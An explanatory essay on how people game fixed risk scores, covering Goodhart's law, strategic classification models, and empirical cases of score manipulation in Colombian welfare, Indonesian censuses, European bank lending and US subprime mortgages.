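# Strategic gaming of fixed risk scores and the case for human discretion

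## The argument that scores can be gamed and judgment cannot

Lenders, tax authorities, welfare agencies, bank supervisors and parole boards all have to sort people or firms by a risk they can't observe directly. Many use a fixed risk score, a formula that turns recorded facts about a person or firm into a number and works the same way for everyone until someone revises it. Others rely on discretion, leaving some or all of the decision to the judgment of an official or expert. Critics of scores argue that people learn to manipulate a fixed formula and that a human judge is the better safeguard, while defenders reply that human judges are easier to manipulate.

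Suppose a lender scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and lends to anyone who scores at least 60. The lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but nobody can know that on the day of the application. The formula therefore uses proxies, which are recorded facts that stand in for future repayment, such as income, existing debts and a history of paying bills on time. It gives points for a long run of punctual card payments because, in the lender's records, people with such a run defaulted less often than people without one.

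An applicant who scores 57 learns that using a credit card and paying the bills earns points. She takes out a card, uses it for groceries she would otherwise have bought with cash, pays every bill, and a year later scores 62. Her income, her debts and the way she handles money have not changed. This is gaming, which means changing a proxy to change the score without changing the quality the proxy stands for. A second applicant, also at 57, spends the same year clearing an overdraft and moving from casual shifts to a steady job, and also reaches 62. This is improvement, because she has changed the underlying quality and deserves the better score. The lender has no way to tell the two applicants apart.

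### What counts as gaming

In *The Algorithm Game*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as deliberately exploiting the gap between a formula's inputs and what the formula is meant to estimate, which they call the key characteristic. Their example is a health score based on food purchases and data from a Fitbit step counter. A person who buys carrots but never eats them, and straps the Fitbit to the dog while watching television, is gaming the score because it rises without any improvement in their health. Exercising regularly and eating well also raises the score, but this isn't gaming because the person becomes healthier.

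"Gaming" does not imply disapproval here, and in this sense nearly everybody games something. High school students take crash courses for the SAT, the American college admission test, and drivers take back streets on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints, whether or not they have been drinking.

Real cases often mix gaming with improvement. A job applicant who tidies up a social media profile may be hiding bad conduct or showing the caution that the employer wants, and Bambauer and Zarsky count only the hiding as gaming. Similarly, a year of monthly bills might teach the applicant with the new card something about managing credit, in which case part of her five-point gain is improvement. No one can tell from her payment record how much of the gain is gaming, which makes gaming hard to measure as well as hard to stop.

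*The Algorithm Game* sorts the tactics into four types. Avoidance means staying out of the formula's reach, as smugglers do when they keep off roads with checkpoints. Altered conduct means actually behaving differently, so the records are accurate, as with the carrots that were bought but not eaten. Altered input means misreporting, such as stating a false income on a tax return or, in Volkswagen's case, using software that made some of its cars report false emissions during inspections. Obfuscation means flooding a system with misleading data, often through many people acting together. More than a million Facebook users did this in 2016 by checking in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest in North Dakota, after a rumour that police were using check-ins to identify protesters.

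These tactics call for different responses. A lender can catch a false income by checking payslips, but checking does nothing about the applicant with the new card, because every entry in her record is true. American law makes a similar distinction: statutes commonly prohibit altered input, as in tax returns and sworn testimony, but taking out a card and paying it off is legal. The distinction is not sharp, as Bambauer and Zarsky admit. The Fitbit on the dog, for example, records real steps that its user did not take.

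Gaming also takes information, time and money, and sometimes a willingness to lie, so some people do more of it than others. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that wealthier and better-educated people will usually come out ahead, and that people who cannot or will not game end up subsidising those who do. Much of the harm comes from this unevenness. If every applicant gained exactly five points, the lender could raise the cutoff to 65 and make the same decisions as before. When some gain ten points and others none, gaming distorts the ranking, and in the extreme case the score reflects little except a person's readiness to game.

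### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

People who think this kind of decay is inevitable usually appeal to one of three statements from the mid-1970s. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, in which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a paraphrase from the 1990s. Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities, not flukes, and that these depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The lender's finding about punctual card payers was true of people who had no idea that punctuality would earn them points.

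In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how governments evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples came from police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed. In this case the officials are gaming the measure, which leads to a wrong sentence as well as a misleading statistic. Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also noted that some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, had held up fairly well so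 far, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

The American economist Robert Lucas described a mechanism in the same year. People take policy into account when they decide what to do, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Lucas was writing about models of whole economies, but adopting a credit score is also a change of policy. The link between punctual payments and repayment in the lender's files reflects choices people made under the old policy, and they will choose differently under the new one.

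Lucas's critique also suggests a remedy. An analyst who knows what people want, and how hard it is for them to manipulate a proxy, can predict their response and allow for it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, do this for modern scoring methods. They derive adjusted formulas that predict as well from manipulated data as the original formula did from clean data. The adjustment requires the statistician to know how hard manipulation is for the people being scored, which is hard for a real lender to know. Still, Goodhart, after whom the law is named, treats the collapse it describes as something a statistician can sometimes correct.

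### From gaming to discretion

Neither Goodhart nor Lucas was arguing that officials should decide cases by judgment. Campbell had little faith in the idea, and in the same 1976 paper he scolded administrators for trusting their own partisan judgment over a lottery. The step from "people game scores" to "leave the decision to a person" needs an argument of its own, and it has four premises:

1. People game a score when they know how it works.
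2. People find out how a score works, whatever its owner would prefer.
3. Human judgment is harder to game than a formula.
4. No remedy short of discretion is enough to repair a score that people game.

Someone can accept that people learn about scores and game them, and still reject the case for human discretion. Those two claims show only that a score gets worse over time. They don't show whether a human judge would do any better.

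The view that scores become known has decent support, at least in credit. American law requires disclosure of the main factors that lowered a person's credit score. Gamba and Hennesy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, quote a 2018 statement from Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, that lenders in markets where regulators scrutinise scoring must be able to trace each variable's effect on the score and explain it to regulators and consumers. But people who know which factors count may not know how much each one counts, and Bambauer and Zarsky describe credit models as closely guarded trade secrets. Not everyone who learns about a score acts on it, either, and some writers think gaming is much rarer than people who make this argument suppose.

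Bambauer and Zarsky argue that machine rules are more open to systematic gaming than human ones because they are more rigid and consistent. A formula gives the same points for the same facts at every branch, every day. Whatever worked for one applicant will work for the next, so people have a reason to find out what works and pass it on. Loan officers are less predictable targets, since an approach that wins over one may irritate another.

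Bambauer and Zarsky heavily qualify this point, calling the contrast between algorithms and human discretion a false one. They argue that people who sort other people also apply rules to proxies, sometimes by instinct and without being able to state the rules, including in assessments called "holistic". They see human judgment as less regular than an algorithm. Two officials may weigh the same fact differently, one official may weigh it differently from month to month, and colleagues may not agree on what a successful decision would look like. Written guidance reduces this difference. Police on American interstate highways have worked from a list of signs that a driver might be carrying drugs, and smugglers who learn such a list can adjust to it much as they would to a computer's.

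This qualification weakens the case for judgment. If human judges are harder to game only because they are inconsistent, the protection comes from noise, which also causes errors. No applicant could game a lottery for loans, but it would give the lender no information about who will repay. A stronger case for discretion would have to rest on something officials know that the formula leaves out. Human judges may also be easier to influence than a formula. Bambauer and Zarsky describe the right to a jury trial as, in part, a legal endorsement of gaming, since defence lawyers understand that jurors are often easier to sway than a judge sitting alone.

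To limit gaming, the designer of a score can hide the formula, change it often, add some randomness, collect more data, or rely on facts that people cannot easily change. Bambauer and Zarsky doubt that any of these will fully restore the accuracy lost to gaming, and each has drawbacks. Relying on facts such as a person's neighbourhood or occupation, for example, shifts errors onto people who live in poorer places or do lower-paid work. Still, Bambauer and Zarsky think the gain in accuracy can outweigh the drawbacks, and a remedy's failure to match an ungamed score does not make discretion the better choice if human judges are even less accurate. The useful question, as they frame it, is whether proxies that look better than the alternatives can become worse once people start to game them.

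Formulas are adopted largely because they often predict better than human judgment when tested on past cases. But the people in those cases mostly had no reason to game the formula, which did not exist or did not affect them. Gamba and Hennesy build their analysis of credit scoring on the difference between borrowers who have a reason to game a formula and those who don't. An earlier group of borrowers supplies clean data because no lender was using it to set their interest rates. A later group faces a published formula and can pay to raise its numbers. A proxy's coefficient, estimated from the first group, still fits the second only if the proxy had no predictive value to begin with, so every useful proxy is vulnerable to gaming to some degree. Gamba and Hennesy also quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who worries that scores may no longer mean what they once did because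 people work so hard to raise them.

A test on old loan files measures how well a formula predicts when applicants aren't responding to it. The loan officers who decided those cases faced applicants who were already trying to impress them, so the officers' record already includes the effects of any manipulation. The comparison therefore overstates how well the formula would perform relative to loan officers once applicants respond to it, by an amount that can't be determined from old files alone.

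## How people respond to a scoring rule they know

A lender that could predict how applicants will respond to its formula could allow for the response in advance, as Lucas's critique suggests. Strategic classification, which models scoring as a game in which the people scored respond to the rule, studies when this is possible. Much of the field builds on a model from *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. The paper opens with the example of a school that selects its pupils. The number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who learn that the school counts them can buy books that nobody reads.

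The decision-maker, here the lender, first publishes a rule and keeps to it. Each applicant then compares what acceptance is worth to her with the manipulation cost, meaning the money, effort or risk needed to move her proxies far enough to pass. If the cost is lower, she moves them just far enough, since extra points earn nothing. Otherwise she leaves them alone, as do applicants who already pass. The lender can predict these responses before it publishes, so it chooses the rule based on who would be accepted after everyone has responded. In this model gaming changes only the record, so a decision counts as correct if it matches the applicant's original quality.

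How well the lender can do depends on what it costs applicants to change their records. Hardt and colleagues focus on the case where each record has a price and moving from one record to another costs the difference, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. If a proxy costs nothing to change, every applicant can get the points for it, so it no longer helps the lender tell them apart, however well it used to predict. The lender may as well award points in proportion to how much each proxy costs to change, and use its past data only to set the cutoff. Hardt and colleagues proved that a fast procedure of this kind comes as close as one likes to the best accuracy any published rule could reach against people who respond this way. That accuracy may still be poor if the most predictive proxies are also the cheapest to change. They also proved that, for arbitrary costs, even getting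 near the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for large problems.

They tried the procedure on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. They compared it with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that adds up weighted features of a review and makes no allowance for gaming. They kept the 15 most informative features and made rough estimates by hand of how much changing each one would hurt a spammer. Adding words or capital letters does a spammer almost no harm, for example, but removing a link or a phone number may defeat the purpose of the message. They then computed how spammers would rewrite their reviews in response to each method, and deliberately gave their own procedure estimates that were somewhat wrong.

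The procedure still beat the standard method, even when spammers could change their reviews only a little. A hybrid that treated the standard method's output as one more hard-to-change feature did even better across a wide range of settings. The researchers used real reviews but calculated how spammers would change them, so the test shows that the procedure can tolerate mistakes about how hard features are to change, but not whether real spammers respond as the model predicts.

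### When gaming costs everyone the same

Take the lender's scale of 0 to 100 and rewrite it as 0 to 1, so that the cutoff of 60 becomes 0.6. Suppose that the score measures quality accurately as long as nobody games it, and that people with a true score of 0.6 or more are good borrowers. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant. Raising the score costs 5 per unit, so a rise of 0.1 costs 0.5. Nobody will pay more than 1 for something worth 1, so nobody will raise her score by more than 0.2. (Assume that people who would exactly break even go ahead.)

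If applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.2 and the lender publishes a cutoff of 0.6, everyone with a true score of at least 0.4 gets a loan, including the bad risks between 0.4 and 0.6. The lender can fix this by publishing a cutoff of 0.8 instead. Only applicants with true scores of at least 0.6 can reach it, so the lender approves exactly the borrowers it wanted. Those with true scores from 0.6 to 0.8 now all score 0.8. The lender can't tell them apart, but it doesn't need to, because they are all good borrowers.

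Good borrowers bear the cost of this accuracy. If nobody had gamed the old cutoff, the lender could have kept it, and someone with a true score of 0.7 would have gotten her loan without spending anything. Now she must spend 0.5 to get it, and someone at 0.6 must spend 1, the whole value of the loan. None of this spending makes anyone more likely to repay. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a lender cannot improve on the accuracy of the naive cutoff without increasing this burden.

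The lender can still choose how high to set the cutoff. Suppose there are equal numbers of applicants at every true score from 0 to 1. A cutoff of 0.8 costs the average qualified applicant 25% of the value of a loan. A cutoff of 0.7 costs them about 6% and still prevents half of the bad loans. Milli and colleagues think that the right choice in practice will usually lie between ignoring gaming and preventing it entirely. They give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people in need may find it very hard to change what their records show, which is a reason to avoid a strict rule, but every false claim uses up money that others need.

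### When some people can game more cheaply

Now suppose some applicants can game the score more easily than others. Raising a proxy costs half of them 2.5 per unit, so they will raise it by at most 0.4. It costs the other half 10 per unit, so they will raise it by at most 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.8, applicants in the first group can get a loan if their proxy starts at 0.4 or higher, while those in the second need to start at 0.7 or higher. The lender therefore accepts bad risks from the first group and refuses good borrowers from the second, and moving the cutoff reduces one error only by increasing the other.

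| Published cutoff | Low-cost group gets in from | High-cost group gets in from | Bad risks accepted, low-cost group | Good borrowers refused, high-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | none | 0.6 to 0.9 |

In every row, the errors span a total of 0.3. At a cutoff of 0.8, the people with a reported score of 0.8 now include both good and bad risks, with true scores from 0.4 upwards. When everyone can game the score equally easily, gaming is wasteful, but the lender can correct for it by raising the cutoff. When some people can game it more easily than others, the lender loses information it needs and cannot recover it by changing the cutoff.

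Two cutoffs would work, 1.0 for the low-cost group and 0.7 for the high-cost group, but the lender would have to know which group each applicant belongs to. Even when it knows, the law often forbids separate rules for separate groups, as *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) points out. A loan officer who took over the decision would see the same applicants clustered at 0.8 and could tell them apart only with evidence that the score leaves out.

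Hu and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table is general. If one group can game a rule at lower cost than another, any rule worth considering makes only two kinds of error: accepting unqualified people from the advantaged group and rejecting qualified people from the disadvantaged one. Their main example is the SAT, where paid preparation can raise a student's score without making the student readier for college. The model counts the same course fee as a higher cost for a poorer family, because paying it is a bigger sacrifice.

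Hu and colleagues construct a case in which subsidising the disadvantaged group's gaming costs makes that group worse off. Without a subsidy, the institution's best cutoff is about 0.40, which judges every disadvantaged candidate correctly but lets in some unqualified candidates from the advantaged group. If the institution can subsidise, its best plan is to cover about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raise the cutoff to about 0.55. Some qualified disadvantaged candidates now fail. Those who still get in by gaming pay more than before, because the higher cutoff costs them more than the subsidy saves. The advantaged group is also worse off, and only the institution gains. Subsidies don't always have this effect, and an institution can prevent it by continuing to accept the same people after it introduces the subsidy.

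Milli and colleagues looked for unequal burdens in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Among people who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so on average they need more points to reach a given cutoff. A lender that raises its cutoff to guard against gaming widens the gap in what the two groups must spend, even if a point costs everyone the same. If Black applicants also pay more per point, which Milli and colleagues find plausible given the wage gap, the difference in spending grows faster. The gap in scores comes from the data, but the study assumed the cost of a point and did not measure what people spend to raise their scores.

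### Rewarding improvement

People can respond to a score by improving as well as by gaming it. The applicant who cleared her overdraft and found a steady job did this, and a lender should want more people like her. Milli and colleagues allow that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the same rule leads unqualified people to improve. Basing a score only on facts that people can't change would stop gaming, but it would also remove the score's incentive to improve.

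In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a rule can encourage improvement. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the features these activities affect, so it has to reward those features.

They illustrate this with a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and nothing to the homework, while an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework and nothing to the test. Studying is therefore the slower way to raise either mark alone. But matching the effect of an hour of studying on both marks would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. A teacher can therefore get students to study by counting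 the two marks equally, but if only the test counts, they will cheat. If the points simply add up, studying raises the grade most as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of it.

If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would replace an hour of studying. No grading scheme could then persuade a student to study, because she could always get the same marks in 48 minutes and use the remaining 12 to raise them further.

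In general, a rule that rewards higher feature values can induce a given kind of effort only if no mixture of other activities raises every feature by at least as much for less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when this condition holds, a weighted sum of the features is enough, provided the evaluator chooses the right weights. A more complicated formula therefore can't induce any kind of effort that a weighted sum can't.

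A lender could apply this by giving weight to several proxies that a real improvement affects together. A steady job can raise income, reduce debts and make it easier to pay on time, whereas using a new card for groceries helps only the payment record. But the lender has to know how much each activity affects each proxy to choose the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to features that affect one another, and finds that a suitable rule can be hard to compute even when everyone has full information.

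Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a concern Virginia Eubanks raised about a risk score used in child welfare. The score counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Parents who fear a high score may stop asking for help they need, which leaves the family worse off and makes the record less informative.

### How far real people fit the model

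Most of these results rest on three doubtful assumptions: that people know the rule, that they face fixed costs, and that they respond in the best way open to them.

Institutions' earlier decisions can change the cost of gaming. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models two rounds of admissions in which the weights a college chooses in the first round affect the cost of gaming in the second. The paper simulates applicants from published statistics on SAT scores and activities, and compares a rule that accounts for this effect with one that doesn't.

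With 100 applicants in each round, the rule that anticipates the effect made about 27 errors in the first round and 7 in the second, while the other rule made about 26 and 24. The forward-looking college did slightly worse at first, but its weights made gaming harder for the next year's applicants, and far fewer of them tried it. But Alhanouti and colleagues chose the figures that link the weights to how hard gaming later becomes, and a real college would have to estimate that link before expecting a similar gain.

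People also misread rules. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) study applicants who misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people respond with such biases. These biases may help a lender, since a bad risk who works on the wrong proxy gains little, but they can also leave the lender worse off than fully rational responses would. This could happen in the equal-cost example, where good borrowers between 0.6 and 0.8 have to raise their scores to get a loan, and the lender loses those who work on the wrong features.

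The most direct check on the model is to look at scores near a cutoff. In the equal-cost example, everyone with a true score between 0.6 and 0.8 moves to exactly 0.8, so there should be a spike at 0.8 and nobody just below it. Unequal costs narrow this gap but don't remove it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), by Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, later tested this prediction against published evidence.

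The evidence mostly goes against the model's prediction. American credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, though this is a weak test because lenders use different cutoffs and consider other things besides the score. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp show no significant jump at the points where Yelp rounds them up to the next half star, although restaurants have good reason to leave themselves fake reviews. In a field experiment with a phone app in Kenya, even people who could see the exact formula responded unevenly. New York's high school exit exams did show sharp jumps at the pass mark, but teachers caused them by raising pupils' marks to a pass while grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The prediction held for the teachers, who knew the cutoff and, unlike students, could set the score themselves.

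Many applicants could game their credit scores without producing a spike, if they aim at a cutoff they know only roughly and miss it in both directions. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a similar model, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. It produces smooth distributions like those in the data and implies less strict cutoffs than the standard model.

A lender that assumes everyone responds perfectly to its scoring rule will be too strict. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a wide range of ways people might behave, requiring mainly that nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth and that lowering the cutoff never causes anyone to be rejected. Within that range, assuming perfect responses leads to the highest cutoff, and so to the greatest social burden. If even a small share of people never respond, a lender that keeps refitting its cutoff to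 the latest data will never settle on one.

In the equal-cost example, suppose that some applicants never respond to the rule, whatever their true score. With a cutoff of 0.8, the lender turns away the good borrowers among them with true scores between 0.6 and 0.8, while with a cutoff of 0.6, it accepts the bad risks between 0.4 and 0.6 who do respond. If there are equal numbers of applicants at every true score, the lender makes the fewest errors at 0.8 when more than half of applicants game the score, and at 0.6 when fewer than half do. The lender therefore needs to know what share of applicants game the score before deciding whether to correct for gaming.

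## Who games scores in practice: applicants, intermediaries and officials

Researchers estimate how common gaming is by looking for patterns across many records, such as scores bunching on the favourable side of a cutoff, or a formula predicting less accurately once somebody has a reason to game it. The most careful studies come from welfare, lending and health insurance. In most of them, the people being scored did little of the gaming that the researchers could trace.

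Many scores depend on data that somebody other than the applicant records, although models of strategic classification assume that applicants change their own proxies. An interviewer fills in the questionnaire for a poor household, a loan officer enters a borrower's debts, and a doctor reports a patient's diagnoses. Any of them may gain from a particular score and can change it by changing an entry.

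### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could receive welfare benefits. Municipal officials interviewed families at home and entered the answers into a computer program supplied by the central government. The program combined about 24 answers on housing, utilities, education and household make-up into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

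Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of families did not reliably jump at the cutoff score of 47. From 1998, noticeably more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the difference grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover found evidence against several innocent explanations for the jump at 47. Of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers, not many more lead to 47 than to 48, so the formula's arithmetic alone does not explain the jump. A recession in 1999 made many families poorer, but household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no bearing on anyone's benefits, show no jump at 47. The number of interviews in poorer and richer areas stayed roughly constant, which suggests that officials had not simply become better at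 finding poor neighbourhoods.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the answers on file. Most matched the recorded scores, so officials had rarely just typed in a lower score, and most of the manipulation must have been in the answers. They then looked for municipalities where, in a given month, unusually many families had almost the same answers as another family. This flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

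One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and every one of them scored 31. Their files listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Households could hardly have arranged this themselves, and the staff almost certainly noticed it.

Officials probably lowered scores to win votes. In the early years, many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and many municipalities carried out more interviews before mayoral elections. Camacho and Conover call this timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Once officials had the formula, lowering scores became an easier way to win support. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been closer, but only in the six months before an election. The relationship was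 modest, with a one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness associated with a 0.18-standard-deviation increase in the jump.

By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores changed over the decade, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget.

A jump at a cutoff is good evidence that somebody sorted families around it, but it doesn't show who. The evidence against officials is the duplicated answers and the link to elections. Anecdotes about families who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview suggest that households gamed the score too. The size of the jump is also a poor measure of how much gaming occurred, because it misses anyone whose score ended up well below the cutoff, such as the 45,000 people who scored 31 when the cutoff was 47.

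Comparing the years before and after 1998 can't separate the effect of giving officials the formula from the effect of voters beginning to want lower scores. Around the time officials received the formula, the public was learning that an interview was not enough and that families needed a low score. The data also don't show whether the families who benefited were undeserving. Camacho and Conover accept that if these families were in need, the manipulation did some good and the formula needed replacing.

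### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia also scores households on signs of poverty, but keeps its formula secret. The score draws on 34 housing characteristics and possessions, so families might avoid buying useful things to stay eligible. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, point out that a household that fully understood the system would face the equivalent of a 15% tax on its consumption. To test whether households respond to this, they built an experiment into the government's 2015 census of 25 million poorer households.

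Census interviewers in randomly chosen provinces asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, while those in the other provinces asked how many rooms the house had. A second random draw assigned each province a question about either mobile phone SIM cards or modern toilets. Officials had held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would help decide who received benefits. Most questions carry over from one census to the next, so families who heard the television question had reason to expect it again.

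About six months later, a separate national survey asked more than 290,000 households about all four items. Households in the provinces with the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television, or 1.7 percentage points below a base of about 11%. The government doesn't use this survey to allocate benefits, so households had nothing to gain by hiding a television from it. The other three questions had no effect on what people reported, and the difference in reported television ownership had disappeared a year later.

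Banerjee and colleagues then used retailers' sales figures to check whether families had really stopped buying televisions. Sales would have had to drop by 61% to produce a 15% fall in ownership within six months. They did not drop, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the difference therefore came from what people told the interviewers. Phone companies' records showed no detectable fall in SIM cards either, although that estimate is less precise.

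In Bambauer and Zarsky's terms, these households altered the input without changing their conduct. They did so selectively. An interviewer who walks through a house can see the rooms and the toilet, but may not see a television. The researchers also estimated that, if the government had counted televisions, denying one would have raised a family's chances of benefits more than misreporting any of the other three items. The government used none of the new questions in its final formula, but the families had no way of knowing that.

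The experiment is strong evidence that a secret score with many inputs does little to change what people buy, at least over a year or so. It is weaker evidence about how much households misreport to the census, because households in half of the provinces were not asked the television question in the census, so the researchers could compare answers only in the later survey. One extra question among dozens also gives households much less reason to game the score than a published formula would.

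The Colombian evidence concerns officials who knew the formula, and the Indonesian evidence concerns households that did not, so comparing the two countries cannot show whether secrecy prevents gaming. Neither the household survey nor the television sales data would have detected Indonesian officials who altered answers.

### Loan officers who tried again

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank that had taken lending decisions away from its loan officers but still depended on them for the data. The study covered all 242,011 applications for consumer loans at the bank between May 2008 and June 2010. For each application, an officer typed in the customer's details and a program returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The program rejected any application rated worse than the cutoff. The officer could not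 overrule it or add a personal impression of the customer, but could change the entries and ask for a new rating.

Officers had good reason to do so. They could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Managers also ranked them at least weekly. The bank's main system kept only the last attempt at each rating, and officers generally did not know that a separate risk-management database stored every attempt.

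Officers made more attempts when an application had just failed than when it had just passed. At the start of 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 without lowering the officers' targets. The extra attempts moved to the new cutoff. Applications first rated 12, which had passed before and now failed, averaged 0.83 more attempts than in 2008.

| | Cutoff of 14 (2008) | Cutoff of 11 (2009–10) |
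|---|---|---|
| Average attempts when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts when the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults at the cutoff rating, one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Defaults at the cutoff rating, more than two attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

Some repeated attempts are hard to explain as honest corrections, though others could be. One officer recorded a customer's debts as €23,000, and the application failed. It passed when the officer entered debts of €10,000 and a slightly higher income. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

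Berg and colleagues used later defaults to determine whether officers across the bank were only correcting mistakes. If so, loans that took many attempts should be no riskier than other loans with the same final rating. At the cutoff, these loans were clearly riskier, as the table shows. Further from the cutoff, where officers did not need a better rating to get a loan approved, the number of attempts made no significant difference. Defaults were also higher when officers made their changes quickly, and the first rating was more informative about a customer than any later improvement.

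This is better evidence than a jump in scores alone, because the cutoff moved and the researchers could see what happened to the loans. But it identifies only officers who made repeated attempts, and an officer who knows from experience what will pass can enter it the first time. Berg and colleagues found higher default rates among the customers of officers who had used the system more, and suggest that these officers needed fewer attempts to get the rating they wanted.

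The final version of Berg, Puri and Rocholl's study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), reports that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and that those with weak sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. The bank's pay scheme reduced its return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### Lenders that sold their loans

A score can also lose its meaning without anyone entering a false figure. American lenders securitised, or sold to investors, about 30% of new subprime mortgages (home loans to riskier borrowers) in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines how this affected the models that investors and rating agencies used to predict defaults.

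A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to find out things that no form records, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or whether the valuation of the house looks inflated. An investor who buys the loan sees only documented facts, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Because the investor can't verify the lender's impressions and won't pay for them, a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to look beyond the documented facts.

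Interest rates changed as expected under this account. In 1997, the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained only about 3% of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that lenders were relying on a lot of other information. By 2006, the two measures explained almost 50%.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The errors grew as securitisation spread. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, and in most years for those with little proof of income. A lender's private inquiries would have revealed most about these borrowers. When the researchers fitted the model to poorly documented loans from the early years and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of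 the rise in securitisation, the average error was close to zero.

Falling house prices could also explain the model's error. To test this, the researchers gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. This removed roughly half of the error for loans from 2005 and 2006 but made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004.

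They also asked whether borrowers had been gaming their credit scores. A score that someone has pushed up temporarily should fall again soon after the loan. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model did worst for borrowers with low ones. Gaming by borrowers therefore can't easily explain why the model failed where it did, though some borrowers may still have gamed their scores.

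The lenders weren't gaming in the strict sense either, because they did not have to change any proxy. A borrower's reported score of 620 was accurate, but lenders changed which people with that score got loans. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), describes lenders' incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported facts even if unreported ones pointed the other way. Checking the paperwork would not have exposed this. People had screened the early loans, so some of the model's apparent accuracy came from judgment that lenders later stopped exercising.

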